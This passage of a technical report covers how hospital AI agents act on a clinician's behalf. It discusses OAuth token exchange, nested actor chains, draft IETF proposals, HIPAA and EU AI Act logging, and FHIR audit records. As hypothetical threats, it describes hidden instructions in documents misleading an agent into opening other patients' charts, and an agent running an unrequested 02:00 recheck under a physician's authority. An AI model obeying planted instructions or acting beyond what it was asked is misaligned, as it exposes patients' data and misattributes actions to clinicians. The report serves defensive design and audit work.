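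A smaller change would be to name the agent when the user gives consent. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (May 2025) proposes that the authorization server issue a single-use code after the user agrees to let a specific agent act for her. The agent then presents the code with its own token. This ties her consent to one agent without requiring her to hold a signing key, although the evidence of her consent still comes from the server.

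### When the clinician logs off

If Dr Osei asks for the discharge at 14:00 and logs off a minute later, the agent's token for the laboratory system still works until 14:05. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so withdrawing her login token doesn't automatically withdraw the agent's. A hospital can build a way to pass on such withdrawals, but the standard doesn't provide one.

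Four minutes of leftover access is unlikely to matter much, but longer-lived tokens are a greater concern. One sample response in Auth0's documentation shows a token lifetime of 86,400 seconds (one day), and Auth0 advises applications to reuse a token until it expires. With that setting, the agent could still read results for Dr Osei at lunchtime the next day.

A short-lived token, however, can expire before the agent has finished. If a blood test comes back at 16:00, the agent's token has expired and Dr Osei may be in theatre. A refresh token would let the agent continue, and HL7 defines two scopes for requesting one. With `online_access`, the refresh token works while the user stays online, and with `offline_access` it works for as long as the authorization server and the user allow, even when the user is offline.

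A hospital that wants access to end at logoff would naturally choose `online_access`, but it needs to test how its record system handles the request. HL7 describes support for that scope as experimental in the working version of its guide and notes that a request could produce either kind of refresh token.

The products also differ in their support for refresh tokens. Microsoft supports them for background work on a user's behalf. Entra applies its Conditional Access rules again whenever the agent requests a new access token, so a block on Dr Osei's account could stop the agent at that point. Auth0 doesn't support refresh tokens for on-behalf-of exchanges, so an agent that uses Auth0 has to finish while it has a valid token or get another token from the user.

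An offline refresh token would also let the agent make Request 3, the 02:00 recheck that nobody asked for, under Dr Osei's authority. The authorization server would treat the access as valid. The new token would have the same `sub` and `act` values as the one from the afternoon. Those fields record whose authority the agent used, but not whether Dr Osei asked for the work.

The refresh token can also outlast the discharge, leaving the agent able to obtain tokens to read the patient's results after she has gone home. An authorization server doesn't track discharges, so the hospital has to tie the token's lifetime to the discharge, for example by revoking the refresh token when the agent marks the task as finished.

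A change in Dr Osei's job has a less predictable effect. If she moves from ward 4 to ward 6, a record system that looks up her permissions on every call will immediately stop the agent from opening ward 4's records. If the system relies on permissions that the authorization server wrote into the token, the agent may keep her old access until the token expires.

### Consent that covers more than the task

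Dr Osei asked the agent to discharge one patient, but the scope "user/Observation.rs" lets it read the results of every patient whose results she can see. An instruction hidden in a document could lead the agent to open another patient's chart. Her permissions wouldn't prevent this, because she is entitled to open that chart.

Some excess access comes from how scopes work. In HL7's example, an application that needs to add blood pressure readings gets the scope "patient/Observation.c", which also lets it add any other kind of observation. Limiting the scope to a category can reduce the excess, although HL7 considers some of the more elaborate conditions experimental. A wildcard scope that covers all record types also covers types the hospital adds later, so a clinician could approve access to data that didn't exist when she agreed.

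Configuration can also give an agent excess access. Ping Identity recommends that administrators select a limited set of scopes for agents working on behalf of users. If an administrator leaves the scope field empty, the agent may request every scope assigned to the application, although the administrator could easily assume it has no access. Ping suggests that leaving the field empty might suit workflows where people explicitly approve sensitive operations.

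South and colleagues suggest that the user could describe the limits in ordinary language and a language model could translate them into formal rules for the user to review. Dr Osei might write that the agent may read this patient's results and medications but not behavioural-health notes. Ordinary software would then enforce the rules she approved, so a model that later misread her instructions couldn't exceed them. She would still have to catch any errors in the translation, and a ward physician preparing several discharges may not have time to do so.

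### Systems that accept only a username

Delegation fails if the downstream system has nowhere to receive the agent's name. For example, a hospital's twenty-year-old pharmacy queue might accept only a username and password. It can't read a token, so the `act` field that names the agent never reaches its log.

The hospital could put a gateway in front of the queue instead of lending the agent Dr Osei's password. The agent sends its delegation token to the gateway, which checks and records both names, then logs in to the old system. If the gateway logs in as Dr Osei, the pharmacy applies her permissions but records only her name. If it logs in with a service account, the pharmacy records that account and applies its permissions, so the gateway has to check Dr Osei's permissions itself. Either way, an investigator needs both the gateway's log and the pharmacy's to find out who requested an action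 and who carried it out.

For systems that require an Entra user account, Microsoft also lets an organisation give an agent a second account, a user account marked as belonging to an AI agent and linked to one agent identity. The downstream system then receives the agent's own username, so it no longer attributes the agent's work to a clinician. However, the account has its own permissions rather than Dr Osei's, and the call doesn't include her name. It also wouldn't help with the old pharmacy queue, which keeps its own list of usernames and passwords.

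## What happens to the two names when work passes through several services?

Suppose the laboratory results from Request 1 show a raised potassium level. Several common medicines can cause this, so the discharge agent asks another program, a medication agent, to review what the patient is taking. The medication agent looks up the prescriptions in a pharmacy service. Dr Osei has used only the discharge agent, but the pharmacy service receives a call from a program she may never have heard of.

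### The `act` field after each exchange

Each agent makes its own token exchange. The discharge agent trades Dr Osei's login token for this one, which it sends to the medication agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "aud": "medication-agent",
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "scope": "user/MedicationRequest.rs",
  "sub": "dr.osei",
  "act": { "sub": "discharge-agent" }
}
```

"MedicationRequest" is FHIR's record type for prescriptions. The medication agent then submits this token as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and receives one for the pharmacy service:

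```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "aud": "pharmacy-service",
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "scope": "user/MedicationRequest.rs",
  "sub": "dr.osei",
  "act": {
    "sub": "medication-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "discharge-agent" }
  }
}
```

Dr Osei is still the subject. The medication agent is now the current actor, and the discharge agent has moved one level in. In chronological order, the chain runs from the top-level `sub` to the innermost `act`, then outwards through the other `act` claims.

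Jones and colleagues describe nesting as a way to express a chain but don't require it, so the server can drop the earlier name. A server that wrote only the medication agent into `act` would still comply, but the pharmacy service couldn't tell that another agent had come before the medication agent.

### Which names can affect access

Under the standard, a system deciding whether to allow a call may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". The pharmacy service can therefore refuse a call because the medication agent is making it, but not because the discharge agent started the work.

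If the hospital disables the discharge agent at 14:02, after finding that a hidden instruction in a document has misled it, the medication agent's pharmacy token still works until 14:05, and the pharmacy service must ignore the disabled agent's name inside it. The authorization server has a better chance of stopping the work, because the discharge agent is still the current actor in the token that the medication agent submits for exchange. The server can refuse that exchange.

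The standard doesn't explain the rule, but a plausible reason is that the earlier names are weak evidence. McGuinness notes that a reissued token can name inner actors that the server reissuing it hasn't independently authenticated.

The chain can also be misleading even when every name in it is genuine. A medication agent that serves many physicians may hold several of their tokens at once. If it submits Dr Osei's token while working on a colleague's request, the server can validate both the subject token and the actor token and issue a chain that starts with Dr Osei. The standard doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens come from the same request.

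### What one hop can change

The medication agent's developer might find it simpler to call the pharmacy service under the agent's own service identity. The token would then have `"sub": "medication-agent"` and no `act`. It would be valid but omit Dr Osei's name. Later exchanges won't normally restore the name, because each new token usually takes its subject from the token submitted for exchange.

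A hop can also make two agents look like one. Suppose a vendor registers the discharge agent and the medication agent as one application, "ward-assistant". If the authorization server fills in `act` from the registration, the pharmacy token has "ward-assistant" nested inside "ward-assistant". A single agent that exchanges a token twice can produce the same nesting, so an investigator can't tell whether one agent handed the work to another. McGuinness gives shared registrations as a reason not to infer the actor from `client_id`.

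The medication agent might instead ask for more than the discharge agent had. With the scope "user/MedicationRequest.rus", it could update prescriptions as well as read and search them. Dr Osei is allowed to change prescriptions, so a check of her permissions wouldn't stop the update. Whether the agent gets this scope depends on the authorization server's policy. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, but they don't require it.

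### Permissions that can only shrink

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to make narrowing compulsory. The downstream decision would depend on a "composite principal", which is the whole chain of parties. Each entry in the chain records the party's identity, its set of permissions K, the time of the delegation and how long the delegation lasts. Every set has to fit inside the one before it:

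K(i+1) ⊆ K(i)

For the pharmacy call, the sets might be:

| Party | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Dr Osei, K(0) | Read results, read prescriptions, change prescriptions |
| Discharge agent, K(1) | Read results, read prescriptions |
| Medication agent, K(2) | Read prescriptions |

If the medication agent's set included changing prescriptions, it would not be a subset of K(1), and the system would reject the delegation as malformed. The final permissions are the intersection of all the sets, K(0) ∩ K(1) ∩ K(2), which here allows only reading prescriptions.

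The intersection is useful when permissions expire. Until then, it equals the last set if each set fits inside the one before. Tallam requires each delegation to last no longer than its parent, but defines that limit as a duration. The discharge agent could receive five minutes of access at 14:00 and pass on five minutes at 14:04, which would let the medication agent continue until 14:09. Because the system removes expired permissions from every set before it computes the intersection, the medication agent loses access at 14:05.

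#### Does token exchange already allow this?

Tallam argues that token exchange doesn't enforce narrowing structurally, so an agent may receive scopes that exceed what an earlier party in the chain held. The standard indeed doesn't require narrowing, but it allows the authorization server to enforce it. The server receives the old token, including any scope written into it, along with the request for a new one. It can compare them and refuse a wider scope or return a narrower one, and it can stop the new token from outlasting the old. A hospital that controls its authorization server could therefore enforce K(i+1) ⊆ K(i) without a new kind of token.

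Tallam's claim that token exchange has no native representation of the chain is also too strong, because nested `act` fields list the actors. These fields don't include each actor's permissions, so the pharmacy service can't see that the discharge agent was limited to reading and has to trust the authorization server to have narrowed the scope. In Tallam's design, the pharmacy service could check this itself, because the chain includes every actor's permissions and the delegating party signs each step. But Dr Osei would then have to sign the step to the discharge agent, which brings back the problem of giving a busy physician a signing key.

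Compulsory narrowing has other drawbacks. The discharge agent must hold every permission a later agent needs. If the medication agent needs to read allergy records, the discharge agent needs that access too, even if it never uses it. Comparing permissions is also harder than comparing strings, because each service defines its own scopes. Someone has to decide whether the pharmacy's "read prescriptions" fits inside the medication agent's "review medicines".

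Tallam also records the permissions a party held when it delegated. If Dr Osei delegates and then loses her prescribing rights at 14:02, K(0) still contains those rights until the delegation expires, even though a lookup of her current entitlements would show the change.

Tallam built a reference implementation of the decision-making core. Narrowing held in every trial, and decisions took less than 10 microseconds. Tallam gives structural arguments rather than formal proofs and leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

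### Separate fields for the registration, the user and the agent

The Actor Profile, McGuinness's draft for making `act` consistent, addresses the merged agents. It gives three fields separate meanings. `client_id` identifies the application's registration, `sub` identifies the person or service whose authority the agent uses, and `act.sub` identifies the agent itself. The relevant part of the pharmacy token would become:

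```json
{
  "client_id": "ward-assistant",
  "sub": "dr.osei",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "medication-agent",
    "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "discharge-agent",
      "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The two agents can now share a registration and keep their own names, provided the server can tell them apart. Each `act` includes an `iss` that identifies whose naming system the agent's name belongs to, because two vendors could easily both call a product "medication-agent".

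The profile would require changes to existing products. McGuinness classes `azp` as an identifier for the application, but Entra uses it to identify the agent. Hospitals and outside companies would also have to agree on whose agent names to accept. The profile doesn't settle whether the medication agent may act for Dr Osei. Each token can hold only one line of actors, so if the discharge agent asks a medication agent and a transport agent for help at the same time, each branch gets its own token.

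The `sub_profile` labels come from a companion draft, *OAuth 2.0 Entity Profiles* (Mora, Dingle and McGuinness, 2026). They classify a party as a user, a service, an AI agent or one of several other types, and a similar `client_profile` field classifies the application. A party can have more than one label. For example, "user ai_agent" describes an AI agent that works as a digital employee, so it would suit the user accounts that Microsoft lets organisations create for agents.

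A label is only as reliable as the server that assigns it. Mora and colleagues leave the method of verification to each deployment and acknowledge that it can be hard to establish objectively whether something is an AI agent. If an actor has no label, the Actor Profile requires systems that apply different rules to different types of actor to treat that actor as unclassified, rather than assume it is a person or an ordinary program.

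### Evidence for the earlier hops

If one hospital server issues every token, the pharmacy service has to trust only that server. If the pharmacy service belongs to an outside company, the hospital's server may add the discharge agent to the chain and the company's server may add the medication agent. The final token then has only the company's signature, so the pharmacy service has to trust that the company's server copied the discharge agent's name correctly.

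*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each server sign a receipt for the actor it adds. The receipts travel in the token, and each contains a hash of the receipt before it, so altering an old receipt breaks the link. The pharmacy service could then verify the hospital's own signature on the discharge agent's hop.

Receipts show that trusted servers vouched for the names. They don't record the scope at each hop, so they wouldn't reveal that the medication agent had obtained wider permissions. A server may also start issuing receipts partway along a chain, so a recipient that needs the full history must require receipts for every hop.

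If the company knows Dr Osei by a different identifier, the subjects on the receipts will differ, and a receipt from another physician's task that names the same agent could be mistaken for one from Dr Osei's. McGuinness tells recipients not to rely on receipts with different subjects for access decisions unless they can confirm that both identifiers belong to the same person.

A compromised server could still sign a receipt for an agent that took no part. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore has the agent sign as well. Before the server issues the pharmacy token, the medication agent signs a statement that names itself and Dr Osei, and gives the pharmacy service as the target. The server checks the statement and puts it in the token, where the pharmacy service can check it again with the agent's public key.

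Every agent then needs a signing key, and every recipient needs a trusted source for each agent's public key. The token also grows with each hop. The pharmacy service must reject tokens without proofs, because otherwise a server could invent an agent's participation and leave the proof out. The proof covers the target system but not the operation, so the same proof would be valid for reading a prescription or changing one. The proof also would not help if a hidden instruction had misled the medication agent, because the agent would still sign with its own key.

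### How much of the chain to disclose

RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for extending, preserving or hiding the chain of actors over several exchanges. To address this gap, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the server create an identifier when the work starts and keep it through every exchange. Under the proposal, an actor joins the chain only when it acts towards another system, so the pharmacy service doesn't join just by receiving a call.

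They define three levels of disclosure:

| Disclosure | Actors named in the pharmacy token |
|---|---|
| Full | Medication agent and discharge agent |
| Subset | An ordered selection made by the authorization server, or none |
| Actor-only | Medication agent |

Hiding part of the chain can protect the patient. If the work began with a "psychiatric-discharge-agent", that name alone would reveal something about her to an outside pharmacy. But a pharmacy service that accepts only requests that came through an approved ward agent needs that agent's name. Prasad and colleagues rule out actor-only disclosure for decisions that depend on the path. Under ordinary RFC 8693 rules, earlier actors can't count in access decisions, so tokens used for path-dependent decisions include a field that identifies the profile and its additional rules.

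Each level comes in a "declared" and a "verified" version, which makes six profiles. In the declared versions, recipients rely on the authorization server's account of the chain. In the verified versions, each agent signs a proof of its step, which the server keeps. The token contains only a running commitment, a signed value computed from the accepted steps. This avoids adding a full proof to the token at each hop, but the pharmacy service can't check the agents' signatures itself. An investigator can check them later only if the server still has the proofs.

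### A record of what the clinician asked for

None of these chains contains Dr Osei's actual request. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for audit records that link intent with delegation and execution. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a Human Delegation Provenance token that could hold such a link. It travels alongside the access token and records the person, her request in ordinary language, the kind of data involved and, optionally, the permitted tools and the maximum number of hops.

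The issuer signs this record, and each agent that takes on the work adds a hop with its name, the time and a summary of its action. The signature on each hop covers the original record and all earlier hops. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the token without a network connection.

HDP detects changes to the middle of the chain but not the removal of hops from the end, because no later signature covers them. In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the medication agent's step, not that the agent took it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. HDP also leaves enforcement to other software. If Dr Osei's request was to "check her medicines" and the agent changed one, the token would preserve the evidence but wouldn't block the change. A token with ten hops is about 4 to 8 kilobytes.

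### None of the 2026 proposals is a standard

RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard with the IETF's approval. The 2026 proposals are the work of individuals, and their drafts expire after at most six months unless someone posts a new version. By 5 December 2026, four of the six had passed their expiry dates:

| Proposal | Version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Human Delegation Provenance | 00, active in March 2026 | September 2026 at the latest, under the six-month limit |
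| Entity Profiles | 01, April 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Actor receipts | Editor's copy, April 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Actor Profile | 00, 30 April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Actor chains | 01, 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Hop proofs | 00, 4 July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |

A hospital that builds on one of these drafts may have to change its tokens later, partly because there are many competing drafts. At a June meeting, a member of the OAuth working group reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and asked how the group should choose among them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). That month, the IETF also circulated a proposed new charter for the group that includes delegation to automated agents as a work item.

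A related document on carrying identity between organisations is further along than the Actor Profile. The IETF's steering group invited final comments by 11 May on making it a Proposed Standard (IESG, *Last Call*, 2026). McGuinness describes that document as covering the subject's identity and the Actor Profile as covering the actors. The rules for sending Dr Osei's name to an outside pharmacy are therefore closer to becoming a standard than the rules for naming the agents that acted for her.

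## Why must downstream logs separate platform actions from a clinician's?

The laboratory system records each request from the discharge agent in its access log. Nobody ever reads most of these entries. When someone does, it's usually because something has gone wrong, and they have to work out who did what from a name and a time.

### Who reads the access log

Privacy officers read these logs to catch snooping, when staff open the records of patients they have no reason to look up. The HIPAA Security Rule, which covers electronic health information, requires US hospitals to review audit logs and access reports regularly. Hospitals must also apply "appropriate sanctions" to staff who break security policies, according to *Part 164—Security and Privacy* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

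HIPAA Journal describes two older cases in which routine audits of access logs caught employees who had been opening records improperly for more than a year. In one, several staff members had viewed a celebrity's record. Such audits work only if a person's name in the log means that person opened the record.

An incident reviewer needs to know how far a problem spread. Suppose a hidden instruction in a referral letter misled the discharge agent between 14:00 and 16:00. The Security Rule requires the hospital to respond, reduce the harm as far as practicable and document the outcome, so the reviewer needs a list of every record the agent opened in that period. If the agent was working for forty physicians and the log records only their names, the reviewer can't separate its reads from theirs. Treating every record opened under those names as compromised would needlessly alarm many patients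 whose records the agent never opened. The reviewer also has to decide what to shut down. Locking Dr Osei's account would keep her from her patients and leave the agent running for the other thirty-nine physicians.

Even the agent's name may not be specific enough. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at the IETF's 127th meeting about the difference between software and one running instance of it. If ten copies of the discharge agent share an identity and only one read the letter, the reviewer needs to know which copy made each call.

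The log may be the main evidence against a clinician accused of improper access. If a hospital colleague who is also Dr Osei's patient complains that someone read her results at 02:00, and the log doesn't separate the agent's actions from Dr Osei's, Dr Osei may have to prove that she was asleep. The same ambiguity lets a guilty clinician claim that the agent opened the chart.

Patients who ask who has opened their record may have a particular person in mind, such as a former partner who works at the hospital. If the list they get shows only "discharge-agent" three hundred times, they can't tell whether that person prompted any of the requests.

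Flanagan considers legal liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did would help a court decide who is liable. The court also needs to trust the log. Oswal and Cadeddu object that the party whose conduct is in question usually writes, stores and displays the log, which is good enough for debugging but not for a dispute.

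### Two ways to name the wrong party

A log with room for one name will mislead some of these readers whichever name it contains:

| Request | Log names only Dr Osei | Log names only the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1, the results she asked for | Shows who asked, but implies that she opened them herself | Shows which program made the call, but not who asked |
| Request 3, the 02:00 recheck nobody asked for | Shows her reading a chart in the middle of the night | Accurate |

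Logging Request 1 under Dr Osei's name could matter if the patient later comes to harm. The results showed a raised potassium level, and an entry that records her as opening them at 14:01 could be used as evidence that she knew about it and did nothing. In fact, the agent had fetched the results and she hadn't yet seen them.

A log that names only the agent can hide snooping. A physician who is curious about a neighbour's results could ask the agent for them instead of opening the chart. If the physician has permission to open that chart, no permission check will stop the request. The log would show only that an approved program read a laboratory result, which happens thousands of times a day.

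To avoid both errors, the log needs to record who asked for the work (if anyone did), which program made the call, and what prompted it. The first two aren't enough, because a refresh token can make them the same for Request 3 as for Request 1. A reference to the original request, or a label for scheduled work, would distinguish the requests.

### How agent traffic hides unusual access

Hospitals can also look for snooping statistically, by comparing each person's activity with their usual baseline. Agent actions logged under clinicians' names distort that baseline.

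Suppose Dr Osei opens an average of 30 charts a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the monitoring software raises an alert at three standard deviations above that average, which is 30 + 3 × 5 = 45 charts. If she snoops on 20 extra patients one day, her total of about 50 triggers an alert.

Now suppose the agent also opens an average of 90 charts a day under her name, with a standard deviation of 20 because the number of discharges varies. Her apparent average rises to 120. If the two counts vary independently, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6, and the threshold rises to about 182. The same 20 extra charts bring her total to 140, well below the threshold.

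Until the software adjusts to the new traffic, every physician who uses the agent triggers an alert every day, because a normal day's 120 charts exceed the old threshold of 45. The privacy officer may start to ignore these alerts. The time of day also becomes less useful. A ward physician reading charts at 02:00 used to warrant a question, but it means little if the agent rechecks results every night under physicians' names.

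Moving all the agent's traffic to a service account would restore Dr Osei's baseline of 30 charts. But she could then use the agent to snoop without affecting that baseline, and 20 extra charts would be hard to notice in the total for an account that serves six wards. The hospital needs to count the charts she opens separately from those she asks the agent to open, which it can do only if the log records both her name and the agent's.

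### What the US Security Rule requires

The Security Rule's requirements for access and logging are in 45 CFR 164.312, which dates from 2003 and was last amended in 2013. Four of them, as set out in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, bear directly on agents:

- **Access control.** Systems may admit only people and "software programs" to which the hospital has granted access rights.
- **Unique user identification.** The hospital must assign "a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity".
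- **Audit controls.** The hospital must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information.
- **Authentication.** The hospital must verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed.

An agent with its own service identity easily fits the access requirement, because that requirement mentions software programs. The identification requirement is less clear, because the rule's definition of a user, "a person or entity with authorized access", doesn't mention software. A hospital could argue that the agent is only a tool of Dr Osei, who already has an identifier.

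Section 164.312 doesn't mention AI agents or delegation, and it doesn't list what a log entry must contain, so a hospital that logs the agent's calls under Dr Osei's name alone isn't clearly in breach of the wording. The stronger argument against the practice is that it undermines the rule's purpose. An identifier shared by a person and a program can't be used to track either reliably, and a reviewer can't properly examine activity without knowing which of them was active.

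The US Department of Health and Human Services' *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (January 2025) proposed extensive changes to the rule. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it would change the audit requirement to one for "audit trail and system log controls". Hospitals would have to monitor all activity in their systems in real time for signs of unauthorized access, and document an audit at least once every 12 months. Real-time monitoring would make distorted baselines a more pressing problem, because they would trigger false alarms throughout the day.

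These changes are still only a proposal. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the federal regulatory agenda now classes them as a "long-term action" and projects a final decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026. In November 2026, the EHR Association wrote in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the next step might be a final rule or a new proposal. The current rule remains in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

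HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, but it amends the separate Privacy Rule. According to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026), it mainly covers patients' access to their own health information and the sharing of information to coordinate care.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. This requirement does not extend to the laboratory system's log unless that system is also a high-risk AI system. An agent that complies with Article 12 could therefore log the 02:00 recheck as its own while the laboratory system attributes it to Dr Osei.

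Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. It has no equivalent requirement to name the clinician behind an agent's request. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are still insufficient for compliance when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. This is a good reason to record who asked for what, but the paper reads more into Article 12 than the wording states.

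The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws listed in Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* includes medical devices in the later group. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, which may matter to publicly run hospitals.

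A discharge agent that only fetches results and drafts summaries may never count as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the 2026 regulation's preamble excludes from this category systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or service efficiency. The hospital would still have to check whether the agent is high-risk for other reasons.

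### Does forwarding the clinician's token make the log accurate?

Fire Arrow, a vendor of software for FHIR records, recommends in *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data* that an agent reuse the clinician's login, with the agent service attaching the clinician's token to every request it sends to the record server. Fire Arrow argues that this gives the agent the clinician's permissions, and that "Audit trails are accurate" because the server logs the actual user instead of a generic AI account. South disagrees about the log, writing that a system that logs an agent's call in the same way as the user's own creates a "black hole for accountability and forensics".

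#### Permissions

Fire Arrow is largely right about permissions. As with other delegated credentials, the server would stop Request 2, and a hidden instruction couldn't give the agent access to any record that Dr Osei couldn't see. As another safeguard, Fire Arrow's sample code has the model plan the searches but uses ordinary software to add the patient's ID to each one before sending it. This makes it harder for a hidden instruction to redirect a search to another patient.

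However, forwarding gives the agent service all the permissions of Dr Osei's token. Fire Arrow describes its design as read-only, but that limit comes from the agent service's code, which sends only read and search requests. If she is allowed to change records on that server, an attacker who took over the agent service could use her token to change them. With a token exchange, the authorization server could issue a read-only token instead.

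#### Attribution

The log accurately records whose permissions the server applied, which a service account shared by six wards can't show. But Fire Arrow acknowledges that the server "cannot distinguish" a direct call from an agent's, so Dr Osei's name on Request 1 can't show whether she opened the potassium result herself.

Request 2 causes a worse problem. The server refuses it and, if it logs failed attempts, records that Dr Osei tried to open a restricted behavioural-health note, even though the model, not she, chose that search. A privacy officer looking for staff with repeated refusals could then investigate her. Fire Arrow's pre-launch checklist wouldn't reveal this, because it has the hospital confirm that the agent's requests appear under the correct user, and they do.

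Fire Arrow recommends a service account for scheduled jobs and background monitoring, when no user is present, with a dedicated role code that makes the account's access easier to audit. This is a sensible way to handle Request 3. If the hospital follows it, the 02:00 recheck appears under the agent's account, and Dr Osei's name appears only on work she requested. The log then separates platform actions from clinician-initiated ones, though it still can't distinguish the charts she opened from those the agent opened for her. The agent runtime must also use the right credential every time. If her forwarded token is still valid at 02:00 and the runtime uses it, the log will wrongly record the recheck under her name.

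#### How well South's alternative works

South gives no figures for how often systems log agents and users identically, but Fire Arrow's description confirms that it happens with at least one product. South proposes a delegation token that carries both identities and a checkpoint, such as a gateway, that logs both. The hospital then gets an accurate record of the caller, and the clinician's permissions still limit what the agent can do, which is the main benefit of forwarding. Forwarding is still convenient because it works with the server's existing access rules.

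Even with delegation, the laboratory's log may contain only one name if only the gateway logs both. Delegation tokens also don't help when an agent operates a screen as a person would, clicking through the health record in Dr Osei's session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's.

As a stopgap, a hospital that has to forward clinicians' tokens can have the agent runtime log every call with its exact time and the request behind it. An investigator could then match those calls to the entries under Dr Osei's name and treat the rest as hers. But if the runtime's log missed a call, she would be blamed for something the agent did.

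### The privacy cost of naming everyone

More detailed logs also reveal more about the people in them. South describes a tension between accountability and privacy, because the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to follow a person across services and profile their behaviour. Flanagan adds that requests to agents can reveal what someone was trying to achieve, as well as what they did. For example, an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer knowing reveals far more than visits to several airline websites.

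Within a hospital, the objection to naming clinicians is fairly weak, since access logs already name them and US law requires identifiers that track users. Recording their requests is more intrusive. A timed log of everything Dr Osei asked the agent would show when she was unsure of a dose or slow to follow up a result. Managers could use it to measure her productivity, and she might stop asking questions that would have helped a patient. The hospital could keep the wording of requests in a separate store that only investigators can open, and put only a reference number in the ordinary log.

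The objection is stronger when a call leaves the hospital. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. South suggests cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, that would let an agent prove it is allowed to read medical data without revealing its identity, but considers them hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations.

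A simpler option is to use numbers in place of names. The Security Rule allows the hospital's own identifiers to be numbers, and the hospital could give an outside pharmacy one number for Dr Osei and an outside laboratory a different one, so that the two companies couldn't use her identifier to link their records of her work. The hospital would have to protect the list that connects the numbers to her and keep it for as long as either company keeps its logs, because without it nobody could trace an entry back to her.

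## What do today's audit records say about who acted?

If the laboratory system uses FHIR, it can log Request 1 as an AuditEvent, FHIR's standard record of who did what to which data. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, from the draft of FHIR's sixth release, requires only the type of event, the time of recording, at least one party and the system that reports the event. The patient, the outcome and the time of the event are optional. Two hospitals can therefore both keep valid AuditEvents even if only one can tell Dr Osei's actions from her agent's.

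### Several parties, one requestor

A FHIR AuditEvent records the parties to an event in its `agent` field. Each `agent` entry can be a person, organisation, device or software with some responsibility for the event, so an AuditEvent for Request 1 can have one entry for Dr Osei and another for the discharge agent. A `requestor` flag marks the party that started the activity, and HL7 allows only one requestor per event.

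Dr Osei is the obvious requestor for Request 1, but she asked for a discharge, and the model selected the potassium result to look up. The requestor flag shows whose request started the work, and a reader could easily take it to mean that she chose this record.

Longer lists are harder to interpret. When the discharge agent passes work to the medication agent, the pharmacy service could list Dr Osei and both agents. The flag would mark Dr Osei but wouldn't show which agent was working for which. A change request to HL7 described the same problem with two practitioners who work for different organisations, and cited Provenance, a related FHIR record that already has a field for the party someone acts for. HL7's security group accepted the request with modifications, by six votes to none. The `agent` entry in the sixth-release draft still has no core field for this relationship, so a hospital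 would need an extension or its own convention.

HL7 also recommends that every system involved in an event record its own AuditEvent. The agent runtime, a gateway and the laboratory system might each log Request 1. HL7 considers the duplicates helpful because differences between them can reveal a security problem. For example, if the laboratory system logs a call from the discharge agent at 02:00 and the runtime has no record of it, someone else may be using the agent's credentials.

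### Which parts of the token reach the log

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is an organisation that publishes instructions for using health-data standards together. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* specifies how to copy the contents of an OAuth token into an AuditEvent. Version 1.1.4, active since 31 October 2025, is still a trial version and uses FHIR's fourth release. Its fullest pattern treats the main token fields as follows:

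| Token field | Place in the AuditEvent |
|---|---|
| `sub` (the subject) | Identifier in the user's entry |
| `iss` (the issuer) | Naming system for that identifier |
| `client_id` (the application's registration) | Identifier in the application's entry |
| `jti` (the token's unique ID) | `policy` in the user's entry |
| `scope`, `aud`, `iat`, `exp` | None |
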